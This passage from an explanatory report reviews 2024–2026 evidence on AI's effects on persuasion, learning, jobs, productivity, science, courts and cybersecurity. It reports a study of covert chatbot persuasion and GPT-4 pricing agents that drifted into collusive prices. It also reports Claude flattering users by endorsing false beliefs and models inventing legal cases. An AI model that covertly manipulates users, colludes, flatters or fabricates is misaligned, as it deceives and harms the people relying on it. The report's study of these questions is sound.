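In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of the conversation. People who use a chatbot to plan a holiday or write an email may never discuss that subject with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to study this kind of everyday use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly assigned them to three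 groups for another eight weeks.

For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The open conversation shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a broader scale, the effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the hidden persuasion (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

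Velez and colleagues attribute the difference largely to a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw the subject mentioned. Lack of opportunity cannot explain the whole difference, though. If the entire effect came from the other 60%, their average effect would be about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, which seems to be far less persuasive than a sustained argument.

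This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly swing public opinion on an issue by adjusting its chatbot for a few weeks, but weaker evidence about subjects that come up every day or about years of use.

### Learning with AI and without it

Researchers can test Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI erodes expertise by letting people practise with AI and then measuring what they can do without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one such trial, with 839 Turkish high school students learning mathematics. Those who used ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students who had no AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in an exam without AI. That loss would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. A second group, who used a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance instead of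 answers, scored almost the same as students who had practised without AI.

In a Stanford University review of November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers they searched on AI in education could reliably test cause and effect. They concluded that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand new material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. In one trial, for example, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse in a surprise test of the concepts. The trials below, all from the review, measured what people could do later without AI.

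| Participants | What the trial compared | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 770 Taiwanese high school students | An AI tutor that adapted the order of exercises, or the same tutor with a fixed order | Adapting the order raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations after five months |
| 211 American undergraduates | AI or traditional resources for learning an unfamiliar topic | The AI group knew more, both immediately and a week later |
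| 58 American high school students | An interactive AI textbook or an ordinary digital one | The AI group scored higher, both immediately and three to seven days later |
| 22 American student programmers | An AI coding assistant or a human partner | AI gave no advantage a week later, and performance fell more after using it |

Experiments have not established that AI helps people who do their own thinking and harms those who do not, though this may well be right. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), none of the trials it reviewed randomly assigned whether the person or the AI did the thinking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, by Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. But they had chosen to ask, and people who were struggling may have asked more often, which could explain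 some of the difference. Withholding answers is also not always best. In a trial with 199 American college students, described by Walker and colleagues, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation learned more than those who first got hints.

Wu and colleagues also found that people performed better with AI than they later did alone. An employer or university that judges people by AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate what they can do without it.

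AI can also affect people who never use it. When researchers gave Turkish teachers an AI tool for preparing lessons, the teachers' students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the tool. Test scores did not change overall but fell among students of the weaker teachers. At an American university, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Students' revised work improved, but their scores on a later test did not.

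So far, the evidence supports part of Hartzog and Silbey's charge. Handing work to AI can leave people less able to do it themselves, but well-designed tools can avoid this and sometimes help. Very few trials have lasted long enough to show what happens to expertise. In the Stanford group's previous review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted that many studies measured only short-term results, sometimes in a single 20-minute session.

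### When everyone uses the same model

Some effects of AI appear only when researchers compare many people's work. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found a similar effect across cultures. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, and some of the participants got AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. But everyone who had AI help in these experiments used the same model for the same task. The loss of variety may be smaller outside the laboratory, where people use different models for different purposes.

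Tests of a single AI agent can miss behaviour that emerges when agents interact, much as inspecting banks separately can miss risks that arise from their dealings with one another. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) showed this on a small scale in the laboratory. They had groups of language models repeatedly choose names in pairs, with a reward for matching. Shared conventions emerged, and some groups came to favour particular names even though the models had shown no such preference individually.

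AI agents could affect prices and quality in markets. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents running on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market, and the agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of having a better product. If real shopping agents behaved this way, businesses would have reason to spend money on speed instead of quality. But businesses and customers could notice the problem and change their agents, and a regulator could investigate the prices.

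### From one voter to an election

A chatbot that strongly persuades the people who use it may still have little effect on a national vote. Suppose a campaign's chatbot raises support for a candidate by 3 percentage points among the people who talk to it, 10% of voters do so, and half the effect fades before election day. The net shift is 3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15 percentage points, or 15,000 people in a country with 10 million voters. If the opposing campaign reached 8% of voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, it would offset 12,000 of those.

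Even a shift this small can matter in a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A campaign could also concentrate on marginal districts, or on the last few days, when the effect has little time to fade. Reaching more voters would increase the shift most. If a company used its chatbot to reach 80% of voters with the same effect, the net shift would be 1.2 points. But the company would probably have to argue openly to have that effect, and then journalists and rival candidates would notice.

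Getting people's attention is also expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 by conventional campaigning, but that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand. Models have become more persuasive since then, which should lower the cost per voter but does not make people more willing to spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

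We know little about what happens when several persuaders compete for the same person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced one. That suggests opposing arguments partly cancel out, but the study had only 83 participants. The arguments would cancel less if one side had much better AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could also favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

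Changing the result of an election is also different from damaging elections as an institution. Elections still work if the losers accept a narrow defeat in which chatbots influenced some voters. But if the losers refuse because they believe that chatbots manipulated the public, this damages the institution even if the chatbots changed hardly any votes. An experiment that measures opinions before and after a conversation cannot detect this damage.

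Trials of learning also leave out how institutions respond, because researchers give every student the same exam. A university might change its exams to protect students' skills, or lower its standards so that nobody notices the loss. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning whole schools to use AI and following them for a decade, but by then the models and the schools would have changed.

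## What usage logs, payrolls and output figures show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how often ordinary chatbot conversations risk weakening a person's judgement. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

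### What counts as disempowerment

The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs about reality less accurate, leads them to make value judgements that are not really theirs, or leads them to act against their own values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species, press them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

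Under the study's definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver would not count. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI erodes expertise.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

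| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

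More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a loose standard, because a rating of "moderate" from the model would meet it even if a person had chosen "severe".

### Rare cases in a very large number of conversations

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe cases involving value judgements or actions were rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute personal crisis.

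About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

A low rate can still mean many cases. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the measured rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily with severe potential to distort beliefs. But a classifier's mistakes also add up at that volume. If the classifier wrongly rated just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50,000 of those 76,000 would be false alarms. The number of people affected may also be smaller than the number of conversations, because one troubled person may have dozens.

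Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that did not reflect their values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and later regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true figures may be higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. But some of these users probably held their beliefs before the chat. The user usually proposed the false belief, Claude agreed enthusiastically, and the user built on the answer.

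### A rising trend and approving users

To look further back, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it could also have happened because users became more willing to confide in Claude or because different people began to leave ratings. For instance, as models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have reported them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

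Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was just as high when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much lower when they had acted on advice and regretted it. Companies use people's ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will like and are used to guide training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Choosing the answers it rated highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. So training on preferences seems neither to make the problem much worse nor to remove it.

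Kulveit and colleagues' theory concerns a society that no longer needs people's work, and Sharma and colleagues accept that this could happen with or without the individual harms they measured. Their strongest link to the theory is users' approval, since a company competing for approval has some reason to offer flattery that is bad for its customers. The findings are equally compatible with the view of AI as a normal technology, whose proponents say few people foresaw chatbots feeding delusions.

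### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is reducing employers' need for people, payrolls should show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month using records from ADP, an American payroll company. The latest version, from August 2026, includes data up to June of that year. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divides them into five groups.

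The sample shows no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

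The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, but employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay followed a similar trend in exposed and other jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

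Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Comparison between occupations | Gap in percentage points |
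|---|---|
| All occupations, with no adjustment | 17.9 |
| Similarly sensitive to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Similar opportunities for remote work | 15.2 |
| Similar share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| Similar in all three respects | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, even though they began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Education explains up to half of it, and the 8-point gap that remains after all three adjustments is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The role of education is hard to interpret. Pandemic school closures may have left young graduates less well prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, comparing only occupations with equally educated workers hides part of AI's effect.

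Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Feng (2026) quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who calls AI an excuse for layoffs at technology companies that had hired too many people. An executive whose company had blamed AI for its layoffs told Mihov that they were really "right-sizing". Over-hiring may well explain the layoffs at those companies, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap for young workers when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

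They also checked whether exposed jobs were just returning to normal after a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom. The other 17 came after late 2022, when the two groups were back to roughly their pre-pandemic positions, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

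### Why other studies find less

Several reviews are more cautious. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes the effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI Just Yet* reports that an October 2025 study by Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found little effect on workers' prospects and noted that the mix of occupations was already changing before ChatGPT.

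The findings disagree less than they appear to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, so a large change in their employment has little effect on the average. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* concludes both that AI's overall effect on employment is probably small and that it may be part of the reason new graduates face a hard job market.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the data. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP records show a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ on education, health and public administration.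 A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey accounts for some of the difference.

The ADP sample also leans towards large firms and includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. If young people who would once have joined a big company now work for start-ups, the payroll records would overstate the fall in their employment. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels instead associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, though their results became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

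Young workers have probably lost ground in some white-collar occupations, and AI is a plausible part of the reason, though nobody yet knows how large a part. The Junior Loop would begin in roughly this way, with firms automating the jobs in which people used to learn. But the payroll data are also consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect heavy losses in particular occupations too. If the loop is real, experienced workers should become scarce in these occupations some years from now, whereas new kinds of junior work should appear if AI is a normal technology. Mihov gives radiology as an encouraging example. He says hospitals now want more radiologists because AI lets each one read more scans, despite earlier predictions that software would make them useless.

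### A company that tried to double its output

Software developers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so they are a good test of what happens inside firms that use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting.

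The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the order went out, but a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started to use AI and kept growing as they gained experience. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% per developer to AI.

Developers chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes permanent differences between developers but not temporary ones, so a developer who took up AI just as a busy project began would still make AI look more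 effective than it was.

The rise in pull requests does not seem to come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they might once managers start counting. The additional pull requests were larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company paid for unlimited use of AI and already had an enthusiastic workforce, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. Even at this company, there was almost no gain in older parts of the code.

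As output grew, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed about the same.

The slow start fits the normal-technology view, but the change in reviewing fits gradual disempowerment better. Kulveit and colleagues predict that pressure to keep up will make firms reduce human oversight, and this firm did so within months, apparently without anyone deciding to. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company lost nothing measurable, and that firms will keep human checks where mistakes do more harm. The flat reversal rate supports them for now, but it doesn't measure whether the engineers still understand their own software.

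### From code to finished software

Developers can write more code without producing more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

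| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a weak-link model, in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other.

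A simple version of the model shows how strong a limit this is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on finishing it, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

(½C<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21% when AI doubles the code and by only 26% when AI supplies unlimited code. To get much more software, a company would need more human effort or AI that could also review and release the code.

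Selection is again the main rival explanation, because developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to write a lot of code. To guard against this, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same test on coding tools without AI. Their estimate for the earliest tools could also be compared with a field experiment on the same product. However, most of their data come from public projects, so the data miss much of the software that companies write for their own use.

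They then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps became more common after mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data cannot show which.

This is some of the best evidence for the normal-technology view, because it measures the delay between a new capability and its effects in the industry where AI has gone furthest. But the delay lasts only as long as people have to do the later steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, software was already taking over the reviewing. If AI becomes reliable enough to do the remaining steps too, output could rise quickly, and firms would need fewer of the people who do them now.

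### The boom in data centres

AI's largest visible effect on the economy so far comes from building it. Americans now invest about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, in data centres and the equipment inside them. Yet Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the data-centre boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending has risen by 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the increase goes on imports, which do not add to American output.

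Rising share prices have made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These effects come from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, and nobody can observe them directly. Furman warns that one model is not definitive. The simulation assumes that the central bank keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which holds back other investment such as housing.

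The estimate leaves out productivity gains, so it cannot show whether AI is replacing workers or making them more useful. It fits the gradual theories and the normal-technology view equally well. It does point to a more familiar systemic risk. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so if investors lost faith in AI, many savers would lose money at the same time. In the simulation, if the boom ended and those gains were lost, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, well short of a recession.

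### Productivity in the national figures

If AI were transforming work in general, output per hour should be growing faster. Feng reports calculations by Jason Furman showing that it has grown by about 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or roughly 14% in total by mid-2026. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that total. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent improvement comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

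Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more machines or use their existing ones more intensively. Economists try to remove these effects by calculating total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and equipment cannot explain. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version of this measure that grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

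In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trend in each group has stayed fairly steady. They conclude that the economy is still in a "buildout phase" and that AI has not begun to displace workers broadly. One possible reason they give is a bottleneck elsewhere in the work, like the one Demirer and colleagues found.

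Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of delay, so the figures support their view. But the support is limited, because someone who expects AI to change the economy suddenly in 2028 would also expect little effect in the 2026 statistics.

### Labour's share of income

The theory of gradual disempowerment depends more on workers' share of income than on total output. In the third quarter of 2025, labour in the United States received 53.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Bastani and colleagues give a figure of 51.9% for the European Union. Kulveit and colleagues' figure for the United States, about 60%, is higher partly because it covers the whole economy, including government, whose measured output consists largely of pay.

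A record low in labor's share of income fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that AI is responsible. The American share fell steeply between about 2000 and the early 2010s, before ChatGPT was released. Economists have blamed foreign competition, earlier automation and the growing power of large companies, and any of these could still be pushing the share down.

The job losses that might be due to AI are also too small to explain much of the fall in labour's share. Suppose the whole economy had the same gap in young people's employment as the ADP sample, and that AI caused all of it. Young people are a tenth of workers, 57% of them are in exposed occupations, and the gap is about a fifth, so the missing jobs would amount to roughly 1% of employment. Young workers also earn less than average. If output and other people's pay stayed the same, labour's share would fall by well under one percentage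 point.

A much larger fall in workers' share of income would be easier to interpret if it came first in the industries and countries that use AI most. Even after the fall of about 4.5 percentage points in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, workers would receive close to half of all income, and most employers would still need them.

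## Reported cases of institutions under strain

Case reports can sometimes show whether a particular court or scientific conference still does its job well, which payroll and output figures cannot do because they cover whole industries. In most of the cases below, AI left people with more papers, legal citations, software flaws or other material to check than they had time for. They had to limit the amount, change how they checked it, or let mistakes through.

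### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do. A committee chooses the best papers from those submitted. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, STOC's public list for the 2027 conference listed 1,665 submissions.

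According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit them. The committee has 99 members, so the increase raised the load from about 8 papers per member to about 17, and several people usually read each paper.

The committee attributes the increase to people using AI to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Nobody has counted how many of the extra papers depended on AI, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tripled to 60,000. The extra papers are not necessarily bad, since AI has also helped people solve hard problems.

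STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions. It requires all authors to be human, give their names, post the paper publicly and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The limit of five is simple rationing. The video is a new kind of check, needed because reviewers can no longer assume that whoever wrote a proof understands it. The organisers also allow reviewers to use AI. A year earlier, *STOC's Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini for finding mistakes before submission. AI has therefore increased both the number of papers and the conference's capacity to check them.

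The rules have drawbacks. STOC gave up anonymous submissions, which it had adopted only in 2023. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, welcomes this change but worries that the limit will hurt students whose adviser writes many papers, and that the videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks why authors must disclose their use of AI if reviewers are not supposed to hold it against them. The organisers call the rules experiments. They will announce the accepted papers in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the rules have worked.

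Universities have the same difficulty when they hire. A group of theory professors has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends the guidelines but points out that, well before AI, departments were counting papers instead of reading them. Recommendation letters used to help show who had done what in a joint paper, but many now seem to be AI-generated too.

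### Proofs that people have yet to understand

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a good approximate solution is hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper presenting the proof impossible to read without help from AI, and said its key claims were scattered throughout and its citations were often irrelevant.

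AI clearly played a part in this case, but people disagree about whether it did any harm. Software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, and it has checked some of these results, including the Unique Games proof. Mathematicians can therefore know that a theorem is true long before they understand why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argued that understanding is the real goal and solving famous problems is only a proxy for it. They said that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. Christiano's 2019 essay raised the same worry about goals that are easy to measure.

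People may eventually come to understand proofs produced by AI. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to read the proofs and write enlightening versions, though he says repeatedly that this will take time. AI can also help with this. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written account of the Unique Games proof and got one. But mathematicians have mostly won jobs and prizes by proving things first, and they may not get the same credit for explaining a machine's proof.

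Mathematicians have not agreed who should get credit for proofs produced with AI. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, as do STOC's authorship rules.

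### Ideas waiting for a test

In most sciences, AI has sped up coming up with ideas more than running the experiments needed to test them. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

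These are scientists' own estimates, and the survey had no comparison group without AI. Google and Google DeepMind took part in the study. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's own staff, also identifies checking as the new bottleneck, but the company's involvement in both means it is not fully independent support.

A laboratory can benefit from AI even as its backlog of untested ideas grows, if its scientists can tell which ideas are more promising. Suppose it can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number of new ideas from ten to twenty. After a year it has 120 untested ideas, but if its scientists can pick out the better half each month, the ideas they test are better than before. Otherwise they gain nothing and have a longer list to read. Pressure to publish could make this worse. In a 2025 survey cited by Issues in Science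 and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work.

### Invented cases in court

Language models sometimes invent legal precedents. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of rulings about AI-fabricated material. It listed several hundred rulings by the end of 2025, many involving people representing themselves. AI's role is usually well established, because it is easy to check whether a cited case exists and the person who cited it often admits to using a chatbot.

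Courts have mostly responded with fines and warnings. The High Court in London said in June 2025 that lawyers who cited false cases could face contempt proceedings or referral to the police. These penalties work best against lawyers, who have a licence and a reputation to lose. They deter people who represent themselves much less, since many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

Mistakes have also reached judges' own decisions. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court thought AI was probably responsible but could not confirm it. That October, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, told the Senate that they had withdrawn rulings that contained serious errors and that their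 staff had used AI to draft. The drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and both judges tightened their review procedures.

The Georgia order comes close to the failure that Hartzog and Silbey fear, but the court hierarchy they value corrected it. In all three cases, lawyers or parties affected by the ruling noticed something wrong. That protection is weaker where neither side has a lawyer to check citations, and according to Shah and Levy's figures, American federal courts are hearing more people without lawyers. Filings with invented citations are also the easiest bad filings to catch. A long, weak argument that cites real cases takes a judge far more time to assess, and no database counts such arguments.

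### Attacks, patches and a week of outages

Security staff have a similar problem, because AI finds software flaws quickly and attackers can exploit them before anyone fixes them. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the centre's view that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

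Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a report to a regulator rarely establishes what tools the attacker used. The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks. If criminals break into one supplier that serves 300 companies, all 300 may have to report it.

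The usual defence is to install software patches as soon as they are available. But a patch can break something, so careful organisations test it first. They have less time for testing when AI keeps finding new flaws.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The best-supported link to AI is the National Security Agency's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush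 to patch flaws that AI had found.

Clusters like this can happen by chance. If large American organisations averaged one nationally reported outage a week, and the outages were independent, five or more would still fall in the same week about once every five years. A shared cause, such as hurried patching, would make clusters more common, but a single bad week cannot show that the outages had a shared cause.

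### The school in Minab

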